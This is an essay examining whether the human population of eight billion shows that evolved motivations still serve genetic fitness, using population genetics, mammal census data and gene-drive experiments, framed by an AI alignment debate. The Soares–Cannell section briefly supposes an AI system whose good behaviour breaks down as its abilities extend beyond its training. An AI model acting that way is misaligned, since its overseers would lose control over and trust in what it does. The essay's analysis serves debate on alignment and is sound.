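# Human Population Growth as Evidence That Evolved Motivations Still Serve Genetic Fitness

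## The argument from eight billion people

The argument from human numbers is that the size of the human population, now more than eight billion, is evidence that people's evolved motivations still serve genetic fitness (roughly, leaving descendants). Natural selection gave people hunger, sexual desire, love for their children and a wish for status because, in ancestral environments, creatures with those motivations left more descendants than creatures without them. Conditions have changed a great deal since then, and people now use contraception, eat for pleasure and devote whole careers to things that bring no children. According to the argument, though, if the old motivations no longer led to reproduction, humans would by now be few or extinct.

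The argument comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence, in which some writers cite human evolution as a warning and others as reassurance. Its premises are claims about biology and population history, so one can test them without settling any questions about AI.

### How natural selection works

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population vary in their bodies and behaviour, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they do. While all three hold, the population changes from generation to generation, even if food is plentiful. For example, if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either could use up, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population.

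In modern biology the inheritance runs mostly through genes. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene that exist in a population, and natural selection makes some alleles more common and others rarer. Suppose that 1% of an asexual population carries an allele whose bearers leave, on average, 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that the others leave. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard formula for its share in the next generation:

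p′ = p × w / w̄

Here p is the allele's present share, w the fitness of its carriers and w̄ the average fitness of the population. The new share is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or just under 1.1%. This small gain compounds, so after a hundred generations more than 99% of the population carries the allele.

Fitness in this calculation is the expected number of descendants, or of gene copies, that a genotype (an individual's set of alleles) contributes to later generations. The number that any one carrier actually leaves depends largely on luck. Smith and colleagues reproduce an approximation by J. B. S. Haldane, by which a single new copy of the allele above would have only about a one in five chance of escaping early extinction in a population of steady size.

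Biologists also distinguish absolute fitness from relative fitness. Absolute fitness is the number of offspring or gene copies an organism leaves. Relative fitness compares that number with the population average, and it determines which alleles spread.

A large number of offspring does not by itself show what caused it, and neither does a population of eight billion. Symons (1990) objected in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* to colleagues who equated natural selection with mere differences in reproduction. Symons argued that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about design, that the trait spread because of what it did for its bearers and not because they happened to do well for some other reason.

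An organism can spread its alleles without breeding by helping its relatives, which carry copies of many of them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton added this to evolutionary theory in 1964 with the concept of inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, those of its kin. The weight is one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. Selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is their relatedness, b the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c the number the helper gives up. It therefore favours giving up one child so that a full sister can raise three more (½ × 3 = 1.5), but not so that she can raise only one more (½ × 1 = 0.5).

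Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, insist that each offspring be counted only once. A bird that helps its mother raise chicks is credited with the extra chicks, but not with any offspring of its own that it later has because of others' help. Those are credited to the helpers. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, emphasises that Hamilton treated inclusive fitness as a property of an individual organism. A population average can be derived from the individual values.

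### Proxies

None of this requires an animal to know anything about fitness, and no animal could know much. As Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of consciousness*, fitness depends on things an organism has no direct access to, such as the size of the next generation's gene pool. Animals instead have evolved motivations, which are feelings whose satisfaction tended to raise fitness in the past. Each of these motivations is a proxy for fitness. An animal that finds hunger unpleasant looks for food, and an animal that eats is more likely to live long enough to breed. Sexual desire works in the same way, since an animal that mates because mating is pleasant will have offspring without any idea of what offspring are.

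Humans pursue numerous proxies for genetic fitness, many of them only distantly related to reproduction. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (2021) lists fifteen kinds of end-state that people strive for and that brought some evolutionary benefit. They include copulation and surviving offspring, but also others' recognition of one's status and knowledge of where fruit trees are in blossom.

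The link between a proxy and fitness is statistical, so it can fail. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that once a pleasant feeling guides behaviour, an organism can begin to seek the feeling for its own sake, and they give bungee jumping, ultramarathons and binge-watching as human examples. The argument from numbers is about whether this happens enough to matter across a whole species.

### The claim and the reply

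The argument targets a claim that is usually made in a few sentences, as in Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares uses human evolution as the central analogy for alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness in apes, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not reason about their genes. Their human descendants can, but still don't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes. "Instead, they invent condoms," Soares writes, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. Soares adds in a note that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with the deliberate pursuit of fitness. Soares fears that an AI system's abilities could likewise extend beyond its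 training while its good behaviour broke down, an event Soares calls a "sharp left turn".

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, answered that the analogy supports the opposite lesson. Soares had criticised a detail of the mechanism, but for Cannell "all that matters is the score". Cannell treats natural selection as an optimiser and scores humans on what it optimises, which Cannell takes to be something like gene replication count, the number of copies of the genes that define humans. If a typical great ape species scores 1, which counts as a mild success, humans score more than ten thousand. (With eight billion people, this puts the typical ape species at fewer than 800,000 animals.) Cannell concludes that the evolution of human intelligence was a spectacular alignment success.

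Contraception is compatible with the view that evolved motivations still serve genetic fitness. Cannell dates devices like condoms back at least 5,000 years and notes that in every species many individuals fail to reproduce, which is how selection works.

Cannell also says that a real failure would have been a species that reached human-like intelligence and then died out because it had become too clever to reproduce. Archaeologists have found no ruined cities of dinosaurs or elephants, but this is weak evidence that such failures are rare. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that intelligence itself could be so rare that hardly any species ever had the chance to fail. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the human population.

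The most careful version came in a published dialogue between Cannell and a critic who wrote as TekhneMakre, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Let E be the value of a state of the world on the scale of human genetic fitness, and B its value on the scale that human brains go by, which is some complicated mixture of proxies. For roughly 10,000 years people have reshaped the world in the direction of B:

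W(T) = opt(W(0), B), and yet E(W(T)) is large.

If B and E had pointed in very different directions, the effort people put into B should have driven E down. Instead E rose enormously, so any gap between them made little net difference. This inference depends on people having raised E by pursuing B. It also measures the gap from a very low baseline. Cannell compares the outcome with extinction, and said in the comments on the original essay that "success" meant only the absence of failure. By that standard, even a surviving population of a few million would be a partial success. TekhneMakre wanted to compare the actual number of descendants with the number people could have had if they had tried.

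A forum commenter elsewhere argued more modestly that evolution missed alignment with fitness, but not by much. The commenter's evidence was that there are over eight billion humans, and that they dominate almost every ecosystem on land despite contraception, pornography, fine cooking and adoption. This version doesn't claim a perfect match, but "not by much" is in one respect a stronger claim than Cannell's "not a failure", since a population can be far below its possible maximum without being close to extinction. The exchange was still going in January 2025, when *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviewed it at length.

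### The five premises

Neither version lists its assumptions. Set out in full, the argument needs these five:

1. *Numbers are a fair measure of fitness.* Population genetics bears on this, because it can show which quantity selection increases. The standing objection is that selection raises an allele's share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total number of copies.
2. *The species is a proper unit to score.* Here the evidence comes from the theory of selection at different levels, and from cases in which selection among genes, individuals or groups has pulled in different directions.
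3. *Humans score very high.* This is a matter for ecologists, who count animals and weigh them, and for geneticists, who can estimate how large a breeding population left its mark on human DNA.
4. *Evolved motivations produced the score.* Historical records of births and deaths can show where the growth came from. Studies of individual people can show whether those who get status, wealth or partners go on to leave more descendants.
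5. *The success has lasted through the jump in human capability*, meaning the rise of farming, science and industry. The evidence is the record of birth rates, including their recent fall, together with research on whether the wish for more children is heritable enough for selection to act on it.

From these it follows that evolved human motivations still serve genetic fitness.

Cannell dismisses disputes over the measure, arguing that humans do well by any reasonable definition of fitness. This is fair if the claim is only that humans have not failed, since a species with eight billion members is not extinct by any definition. But the disputes do matter for the figure of four orders of magnitude, which depends entirely on counting total copies and adding them up across a species. Relative fitness would give no such figure because, as Smith and colleagues note, it cannot be compared across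 populations.

The argument depends most on its claim about causes. If a species can have a fitness score, population size measures it, and humans score very high, it follows only that humans are abundant. To conclude anything about hunger, desire and ambition, one must also show that people became numerous by acting on them.

### Aiming at fitness and producing it

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two conclusions. One is that people want to spread their genes and choose accordingly. The other is that human motives still produce genetic fitness, whatever people intend. A couple without access to contraception may have eight children out of desire and affection, without ever thinking about genes.

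Soares has a much stronger case on the question of aims. TekhneMakre, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, observes that few men are interested in donating sperm, an extraordinarily easy way to have more offspring, and that many couples who could raise children take care not to conceive. Cannell replies with exceptions: men who go to great lengths to donate, even at the risk of prison, and noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines. In the comments on the earlier essay, Cannell adds an imagined Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin. The Sumerian illustrates an old and common human motive, but it is one among many, and most people who want descendants stop at a few children when they could have more.

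None of this counts against the argument from population size, which requires only that human motives still produce fitness. If Moncoucy and colleagues are right that no organism has access to its own fitness, then no animal has ever pursued fitness directly, and people's failure to do so cannot be a sign that something went wrong when they became intelligent.

TekhneMakre's better objection is that people develop technology for their own purposes, and the power it gives them happens, for a while, to produce more copies of human DNA. To find out what people want, TekhneMakre argues, one should look at what they do once they no longer need that power for something else. Cannell answered that calling the extra copies temporary assumes a future nobody has observed. This is true, and it answers the prediction that the increase won't last, but it doesn't settle whether past growth came from people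 satisfying the desires that selection gave them or from something that merely happened alongside. It also doesn't address the present. If people who get what they want now leave fewer descendants than people who don't, their motives have already begun to fail as proxies for genetic fitness, however large the population is.

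## How humans and livestock compare with other mammals in number and weight

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* gives humans a score more than ten thousand times that of a typical great ape species. Surveys of the other great apes are good enough to check that score.

Chimpanzees have four subspecies. *Apes Overview*, a survey published by Cambridge University Press, gives ranges for the three main ones: 114,200 to 317,000 central chimpanzees, 170,000 to 250,000 eastern and 17,600 to 96,700 western. The fourth is too rare to change the total much. The total is therefore about 300,000 to 660,000 chimpanzees, or one for every 12,000 to 27,000 people.

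Nearly all gorillas are western lowland gorillas. Mongabay's *More gorillas and chimpanzees living in Central Africa's forests than thought* (2018) reports more than 361,000 of them, based on surveys completed at 59 sites by 2013. The population had probably shrunk by 13% by the end of 2018, according to a note in *African great ape populations by range country 2000 and most recent estimates*. There are about 22,000 people per gorilla using the older figure and 25,000 using the newer one.

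Orangutans are even rarer. Roughly 100,000 Bornean orangutans are left, about one for every 80,000 people. There are fewer than 15,000 Sumatran orangutans, so humans outnumber them by more than half a million to one. Mongabay reported in July 2026 that a major study had found the Sumatran population down by nearly 20%.

The "four orders of magnitude" figure therefore holds for each of these apes. It almost holds for all nonhuman great apes combined, which number roughly a million, or about one for every 8,000 people.

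The comparison with apes overstates human success, though, because human activity is a large part of why apes are so rare. A report to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, covers seven species of great ape, all Endangered or Critically Endangered. If loggers and hunters halved the number of chimpanzees, the ratio of humans to chimpanzees would double, even though human motives would serve fitness no better than before. Still, even if apes were once ten times as common, using that earlier number would shrink the gap by only one order of magnitude.

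### Numbers and weights

Apes are also an easy group to outnumber, because they are large, breed slowly and live mostly in tropical forest. Many other mammals are far more common. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) give the fullest census of these in *The global biomass of wild mammals*. They collected population totals for 392 species of land mammal, about 6% of all mammal species, and used them to build a machine-learning model that inferred the numbers of another 4,413 species from traits such as body mass, range and position in the food chain. They multiplied each species' numbers by its average body weight to get its biomass, the combined weight of all its living members.

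Here are four of the commonest or heaviest wild species in the census, set against eight billion people weighing 390 million tonnes:

| Species | Individuals | Total weight (million tonnes) | People per animal | Weight of humanity as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-tailed deer | 45 million | 2.7 | 180 | 140 |
| Crabeater seal | 10 million | 2 | 800 | 200 |
| African savanna elephant | 500,000 | 1.3 | 16,000 | 300 |
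| Fin whale | 100,000 | 8 | 80,000 | 50 |

The white-tailed deer is probably the most numerous large wild mammal, and humans outnumber it by a little over two orders of magnitude. Among wild mammals, the fin whale comes closest to humans in total weight, although there are fewer fin whales than chimpanzees.

No large domesticated species outnumbers people either. The world's cattle together weigh about as much as humanity, but a cow weighs several times as much as a person, so there must be far fewer cattle than people. Estimates of the number of dogs range from about 700 million to a billion, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Humans are therefore by far the most numerous large mammal on Earth.

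Humans and livestock are a small minority of all mammals by number. Rodents and bats make up more than 90%, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals on Earth* (2025). Bats alone account for two-thirds of the individual wild land mammals in the 2023 census but less than a tenth of the weight, or roughly 1.5 million tonnes. Even if each weighed 100 grams, which is heavy for a bat, there would be 15 billion of them. They belong to some 1,200 species, so this doesn't show that any single bat species outnumbers humans, but the house mouse might. The rats and mice that live around people weigh perhaps 200,000 tonnes in total, according to Our World in Data. If half of that is house mice at 20 grams each, there are about five billion of them. This estimate is far too rough to show whether mice outnumber people.

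Small species tend to rank high by number and large ones by weight because small animals need less food. The plants that keep one elephant alive would feed thousands of mice. Ecologists often prefer weight because it better reflects how much food and land a species uses. But weight is a worse measure of fitness than number, since a whale calf inherits no more copies of its mother's genes than a mouse pup does.

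The human position among mammals looks most extreme when measured by weight. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and livestock about 630 million, of which cattle make up about 420 million. Wild land mammals total about 22 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 39 million. Some other animal groups match humans in weight. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) found that a single species of Antarctic krill weighs about as much as humanity, as do the world's termites.

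That earlier census came from the same group and measured everything in carbon. Multiplying by about six to get the weight of the living animals gives 360 million tonnes for humans, 600 million for livestock, 18 million for wild land mammals and 24 million for marine mammals. The 2023 study raised the estimates for humans and livestock by less than a tenth, for land mammals by about a fifth and for marine mammals by more than half. Some of the difference is due to rounding, because the 2018 figures have only one significant digit.

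The human figure is the most certain of these. It is a United Nations population estimate multiplied by an average of 50 kilograms a person, children included. The figures for wild mammals are much less certain. Greenspoon and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 38 million tonnes for land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine mammals.

Luca Santini and two other ecologists argued that even this was too confident, because the population reports behind the census were never meant for that purpose. They used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that ten species made up about 85% of that weight, and that the method gave populations far above what specialists accept. The dispute matters a good deal to conservationists but has little effect on the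 argument from human numbers, since humans would still outweigh those 158 species by seven to one if Santini's figure were right.

### The change since 1850

A later study from the same institute, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), estimated these weights for earlier years. The researchers calculated the weight of humans from population figures by age and data on height and body-mass index. They had much less data on wild mammals, with historical population estimates for just 37 large land species out of about 6,400 known today, according to Pinnock's *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* (2025). They assumed that the total weight of land species without records had stayed the same since 1850, as Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) explains, and they modelled marine mammals from population estimates and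 whalers' catch records.

According to this reconstruction, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has dropped by more than half. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a press release from the Weizmann Institute of Science, puts the drop at about 70%, from 200 million tonnes to 60 million. The paper's abstract gives 70% only for marine mammals and describes the total drop as "more than 2-fold". The abstract's wording is safer because so little is known about most land species in 1850. The estimate also assumes that small mammals stayed constant, so if they have declined too, the real drop is larger.

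According to Pinnock, the total weight of humans rose about eightfold, from 50 million tonnes to 420 million, while that of domesticated mammals rose fivefold and that of cattle fourfold. (The institute's "700 percent" and "400 percent" are increases, so they match the eightfold and fivefold figures.) Part of the human rise came from larger bodies, as the average person became about 30% heavier. Only the growth in numbers counts for fitness, and that was less than sevenfold, from 1.2 billion people to a little over eight billion.

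Much of the human numerical lead over other apes predates modern industry and medicine. In 1850 there were 1.2 billion people, or about 2,000 to 4,000 for every chimpanzee alive today.

### Cattle and the aurochs

The world's cattle together weigh about 150 times as much as all white-tailed deer and some 50 times as much as all fin whales. This abundance does not show that cattle's motives serve their fitness, because farmers decide how many calves are born, which bulls father them and how long they live. Many cows conceive by artificial insemination, which does not depend on the animals' wish to mate.

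Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox that once lived across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa. Like cattle, aurochs grazed, fought over mates and protected their calves, but the last one died in Poland in 1627. Cattle have the same basic drives and exist in enormous numbers, and the main difference is that humans had a use for them.

Domestic pigs and dogs also far outweigh their wild relatives. The world's domestic pigs weigh about 40 million tonnes, compared with 1.9 million for wild boar, their ancestor. Dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes, nearly as much as all wild land mammals combined. Wild land carnivores, including wolves, make up only about 3% of that wild total, so dogs outweigh them by roughly thirty to one.

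Cattle carry the genes of the aurochs in huge numbers, so by Cannell's count of gene copies, the aurochs did extremely well. This makes the argument from population size harder to defend, because the count is the same whether the animals multiplied by following their own drives or because another species bred them for meat and milk.

A cow's motives can affect its fitness. A bull too aggressive to handle is likely to go to slaughter early, and a calm cow that feeds readily may be kept for breeding, so a docile temperament can help an animal leave more offspring. Temperament influences which cattle breed, but the size of the world's herd depends mainly on how much beef and milk people want. If demand fell by half, farmers would keep far fewer cattle, though the animals would feel and behave as they do now.

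A commenter on Cannell's essay came close to this problem while defending Cannell. The commenter proposed total body mass as a good approximation of evolutionary success, then noted that only cattle beat humans by this measure, "obviously only because we deliberately breed them for food". This exception is reasonable, but it depends on how cattle became abundant, not just on their body mass, so the commenter has to ask how humans became abundant too.

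A fall in a species' numbers also isn't safe evidence that its motivations have stopped serving its fitness. Blue whales were more than ten times as abundant before industrial whaling as they are now. Their numbers fell because whalers acquired exploding harpoons, and the whales' appetite for krill and interest in mating clearly didn't stop serving their fitness in the meantime.

### The reply from human behaviour

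Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply to the example of cattle that no other species feeds humans, chooses their mates or manages them in herds. Humans cleared the land, planted the crops and raised the livestock themselves. They also did more than replace other mammals, since Bar-On and colleagues estimated that the total weight of mammals is now about four times what it was before humans began wiping out large animals. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* describes the earlier figure as very uncertain, and later evidence may reduce the estimated increase. Our World in Data attributes the growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and cleared land, all of which come from work that humans did and cattle could not have done.

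The reply does separate humans from cattle, but many animals fall between the two. Rats and house mice come to cities on their own and find food there because they are hungry, so their drives contribute to their numbers. But they would be much rarer if people had not built the cities. White-tailed deer have recovered over the past century to about the numbers they had before Europeans colonised North America, and Greenspoon and colleagues think the decline of predators such as the grey wolf has probably helped them. The deer could not have recovered without their drives to eat and mate, but those drives were presumably much the same while deer were scarce, so they cannot explain the change.

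A similar point applies when humans are compared with their own past. Even if selection promotes total numbers, which is doubtful, the fact that human behaviour increased the population doesn't show that evolved motivations still serve fitness. That behaviour includes a couple having children because they want a family, but also a chemist improving a fertiliser for a salary, whose work then feeds strangers on another continent. Both add to the population, but only the couple leave more descendants by acting on their own desires. People's basic desires in 1850 were probably very close to those of people today, and the population has grown nearly sevenfold since then, so something other than a change in those desires must account for the increase.

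## Total numbers versus share of the gene pool

The nearly sevenfold growth of the human population since 1850 is a gain in absolute fitness. If each parent is credited with half of each child, people in those six or seven generations must have left an average of about 1.3 surviving offspring each.

Natural selection, however, depends on relative fitness. Someone who leaves two surviving offspring has a relative fitness of 2 if the average is one, but only 1 if the average is two. If selection has no general tendency to increase population size, a large population is poor evidence that people's motives still do what selection shaped them to do.

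### The selection equation

Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A and B, in an asexual population. A share p of the population carries A, and carriers of the two alleles leave on average w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> surviving offspring. The average for the whole population is

w̄ = p w<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p) w<sub>B</sub>

Subtracting A's present share from its share of the next generation, p w<sub>A</sub> / w̄, gives the change:

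Δp = p (w<sub>A</sub> − w̄) / w̄ = p (1 − p) (w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>) / w̄

The sign of w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub> determines whether A's share of the gene pool rises or falls. The factor p (1 − p) makes the change fastest when both alleles are common, and zero when only one is left.

If carriers of allele A leave 1.1 offspring each, carriers of allele B leave 1, and each allele starts with half the population, the share of A rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation and the population grows by 5%. If a better food supply doubles everyone's surviving offspring, the population more than doubles, but the share of A still rises to 52.4%, because the number of A carriers and the total population are both twice what they would have been. If a famine halves everyone's offspring, the population shrinks by almost half, and the share of A again rises to 52.4%.

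The same thing happens with anything that parents pass on. Dennig and Tarbush (2026), in *Economic dynamics with differential fertility*, modelled how wealth is distributed when rich and poor people have different numbers of children. They showed that multiplying everyone's fertility by a common factor, even one that varies between generations, changes how fast the population grows but does not affect the distribution of wealth.

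If the carriers of every allele had multiplied at the same rate since 1850, the human gene pool would have the same make-up now as it had then. In fact, some populations grew faster than others and their alleles gained share, but the total of eight billion people doesn't show which alleles gained or why.

Population growth can affect selection when generations overlap. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) explains that early births count for more in a growing population, because a child born while the population is smaller makes up a larger share of it. If a population grows by 1% a year, a child born fifteen years earlier than another counts for about 16% more. Rapid growth can therefore favour alleles for early reproduction, but it still does so by changing how well some parents do compared with others.

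### Gene A and gene B

An allele can spread while making the population smaller. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre described two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes everyone in the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B slightly harms its carriers but helps everyone.

To put numbers on gene A, let non-carriers leave 1 − 0.1p offspring, where p is the share of the population that carries A, and let carriers leave 1.05 times as many. The harm falls on everyone equally, so it cancels out of the selection equation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by 5% every generation, whatever happens to the total. Starting from a million asexual individuals, the result is roughly this:

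| Generation | Share carrying A | Population | Copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 10% | 900,000 | 94,000 |
| 100 | 57% | 420,000 | 240,000 |
| 150 | 94% | 47,000 | 44,000 |
| 188 | 99% | 5,800 | 5,800 |

The population shrinks in every generation, by 0.05% at first and by about 5.5% at the end. If nothing changes, it dies out about 150 generations later. Selection takes the allele from 1% of the population to 99% but leaves fewer copies of it than at the start, which conflicts with Cannell's argument in the same comments that evolution favours changes that increase gene count.

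Gene B, by contrast, increases population growth but becomes rarer. Suppose non-carriers leave 1 + 0.1p offspring, where p is now the share of the population carrying B, and carriers leave that number divided by 1.05. A population of only carriers would grow by 4.8% a generation. But if a few non-carriers appear, B falls from 99% to 1% of the population in the same 188 generations.

In TekhneMakre's own version, the harm depends on the number of copies of A, not on A's share of the gene pool. A would still replace its rival, but the harm would ease as the population shrank, so the population might settle at a smaller size instead of dying out.

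### Selection that shrinks or destroys populations

The ratio of boys to girls at birth shows that selection does not always maximise human numbers. A population needs far fewer males than females to maintain its birth rate, at least where fathers do little of the childcare. The essay *Evolving to Extinction* compares a group in which each mother has two sons and two daughters with one in which each has one son and three daughters. The second group has 50% more grandchildren. But each male in it fathers, on average, three times as many children as each female bears, so a mother there who had four sons would have twice as many grandchildren as her neighbours. Alleles for having sons would spread until the sexes were about equal again, and the group would lose its faster growth. Human mothers have roughly equal numbers of boys and girls, as this reasoning predicts.

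In extreme cases selection can drive a viable population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, modelled animals that feed on a resource that cannot renew itself once it becomes too scarce. An animal that harvests more intensively than the others always has more offspring, so harvesting intensifies over the generations. The population can remain stable for a long time before harvesting crosses a threshold and both the resource and the animals collapse.

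Parvinen and Dieckmann also found extinction in a version of the model where selection maximises a fixed quantity, the intensity of harvesting. This quantity is something like the utility function in Cannell's description of evolution as an optimiser, and maximising it destroys the population.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, produced such a collapse in the laboratory with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They fed it gelatin, which the cells can use only after releasing enzymes to digest it. Every cell nearby can take up the digested food, so a mutant that makes no enzymes saves the resources needed to make them and still gets fed. The bacteria grew in a vessel with a steady inflow of fresh medium and outflow of culture, where a population that reproduces too slowly washes away.

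Normal bacteria grown alone maintained a stable population. When 10% of the starting cells were non-producing mutants, non-producers rose to about 80% in three of four trials, and the total density in those three fell below the detection limit. In the fourth trial, the non-producers became rarer and a sparse population survived. The mutants could not grow on gelatin alone, so by outcompeting the normal cells they removed their own food supply.

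Some alleles spread without helping their carriers. An animal with one copy of an allele normally passes it to half of its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that gets into more than half, in some cases by copying itself onto the matching chromosome. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, built one for the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, which spreads malaria. Mosquitoes with one copy passed it to more than 95% of their offspring, and females with two copies were sterile. The researchers introduced it at a frequency of 12.5% into two caged populations. It reached 100% after seven generations in one cage and eleven in the other, and in the following generation neither population produced any eggs.

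Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues repeated the test in four much larger cages, with mosquitoes of mixed ages (*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, 2021). All four populations died out within 311 days. The drive was as successful as an allele can be when measured by its share of the gene pool, but it left no descendants.

Engineers designed that drive to be destructive, but natural drives are often milder. *Ancient gene drives* describes one that distorts the sex ratio in a North American fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. The drive's frequencies have been stable for at least 80 years, reaching about 30% near the US-Mexico border, and the fly is still extremely common.

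A harmful drive can even make a population grow for a while. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* reproduces a model by W. D. Hamilton in which males pass on only their X chromosome and so have only daughters. The extra females at first bear extra young, so the population grows, but it soon runs out of males and dies out. Someone who looked only at population size during the growth would have wrongly concluded that the population was doing well.

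### Room to grow

None of these cases shows that selection usually reduces population size. An allele that helps an animal find food or resist disease may raise both its own share of the gene pool and the total population. TekhneMakre accepted this only for species that have not yet filled their niche, writing that evolution is then "closer to selecting for increasing gene count". That concession matters for humans, who for thousands of years have been expanding into new land and finding new ways to produce food.

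The three examples below, adapted from Kokko, show the extent of the concession. Each starts with a million individuals of an old type and a million of a new type that is 70% fitter, and ends with the new type making up 63% of the population.

| Conditions | Old type | New type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,400,000 |
| Old type can only hold steady | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 2,700,000 |
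| Total cannot rise | 740,740 | 1,259,260 | 2,000,000 |

The new type has the same advantage in all three cases, so the totals differ only because the conditions do. Where the total cannot rise, the new type eventually replaces the old one completely, and each individual then leaves only one surviving offspring on average. Someone who observed the population only after that point would see no sign of the 70% improvement.

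Bacteria in a long-running experiment have evolved higher fitness but not larger populations, even though they have room to grow every day. Since 1988, biologists have moved 1% of each population of *Escherichia coli* into fresh medium daily. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70% fitter than their ancestors when the two competed in the same flask. But Kokko points out that when the two were grown separately, the evolved bacteria produced fewer cells than their ancestors because their cells had become larger.

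Biologists call selection hard when an individual's fitness depends on how well it suits its environment, regardless of who else is there, and soft when fitness depends on how the individual compares with its rivals. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* describes soft selection as competition for a limited number of "ecological vacancies", and gives body size as a trait that can be subject to both kinds. A large animal may survive cold better, which would be hard selection. It may also win fights over food, which would be soft selection because a fight still has only one winner if both animals are larger.

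A population tends to grow when hard selection spreads an allele, but its size need not change under soft selection, and it may shrink if the winning trait takes resources away from survival or reproduction. Kokko gives the example of trees, which put energy into trunks to outgrow their neighbours, although the forest gets no more sunlight and produces fewer seeds than low vegetation would. Plant breeders have raised crop yields by selecting for shorter plants instead.

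Some human motives probably help the population grow, while others only increase a person's share of the gene pool. A mother's attention to a sick child can save a life without causing a death in another family, so it could add to the population. The wish for status looks more like a product of soft selection, because one person can rise in rank only if others fall. Even if ambition served fitness perfectly in the ancestral environment, selection for it need not have made the population larger. Today's population size is therefore a weak test of whether ambition still serves fitness.

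### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher proved his fundamental theorem of natural selection, often summarised as the claim that natural selection always raises a population's average fitness. The theorem seems to support treating numbers as a measure of fitness. If that summary were complete, and average fitness were the rate of population growth, animals today should multiply much faster than their ancestors did in the Triassic, a conclusion Kokko calls absurd.

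The theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to natural selection. Gardner (2017) explains in *The purpose of adaptation* that this part equals the genetic variance in fitness, so it can't be negative. More exactly, it equals the additive genetic variance, the portion that comes from summing the separate effects of alleles. The rest of the change comes from what Fisher called deterioration of the environment. An animal's environment includes the other members of its species, so it deteriorates for everyone as better competitors spread.

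Gene A shows both parts. When half the population carries it, average fitness is 0.97375. Carriers are fitter than non-carriers, so one generation of selection raises A's share to 51.2%. If the harm done by A had stayed at its old level, average fitness would have risen to 0.97433, a rise equal to the variance in fitness divided by its average, as the theorem requires. But more carriers do more harm, so average fitness actually falls to 0.97308.

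Gardner recounts that biologists at first accepted the theorem as a statement about total change, then rejected it when simple models showed that average fitness could fall. Both reactions rested on the same misreading, which George Price later corrected. According to Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Fisher placed the theorem inside a larger model that covered the rest of the change, with separate terms for the deteriorating environment and population density.

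Gardner takes the theorem to support the idea that individuals come to look designed to maximise their own fitness, or their inclusive fitness where relatives interact, but not the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. The theorem therefore gives Cannell some support for treating selection as a process with a direction, but that direction is not towards larger populations.

### What relative fitness can show about a species

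One of Cannell's two replies to the objection from relative fitness was that gene A might fail in the long run by being too successful, and that this creates pressure on larger units to evolve defences, as they have against DNA that copies itself around the genome. The strength of that pressure depends on whether selection between groups and species can compete with selection within them. The cases above at least show that defences don't always evolve in time.

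Cannell's main reply was that the choice of measure makes no difference, since humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. Another commenter supported this by criticizing relative frequency as a measure, since an allele that reduced a population from a million to ten while rising to 100% frequency would get the highest possible score. The commenter also asked what the score would be if the allele made the species extinct.

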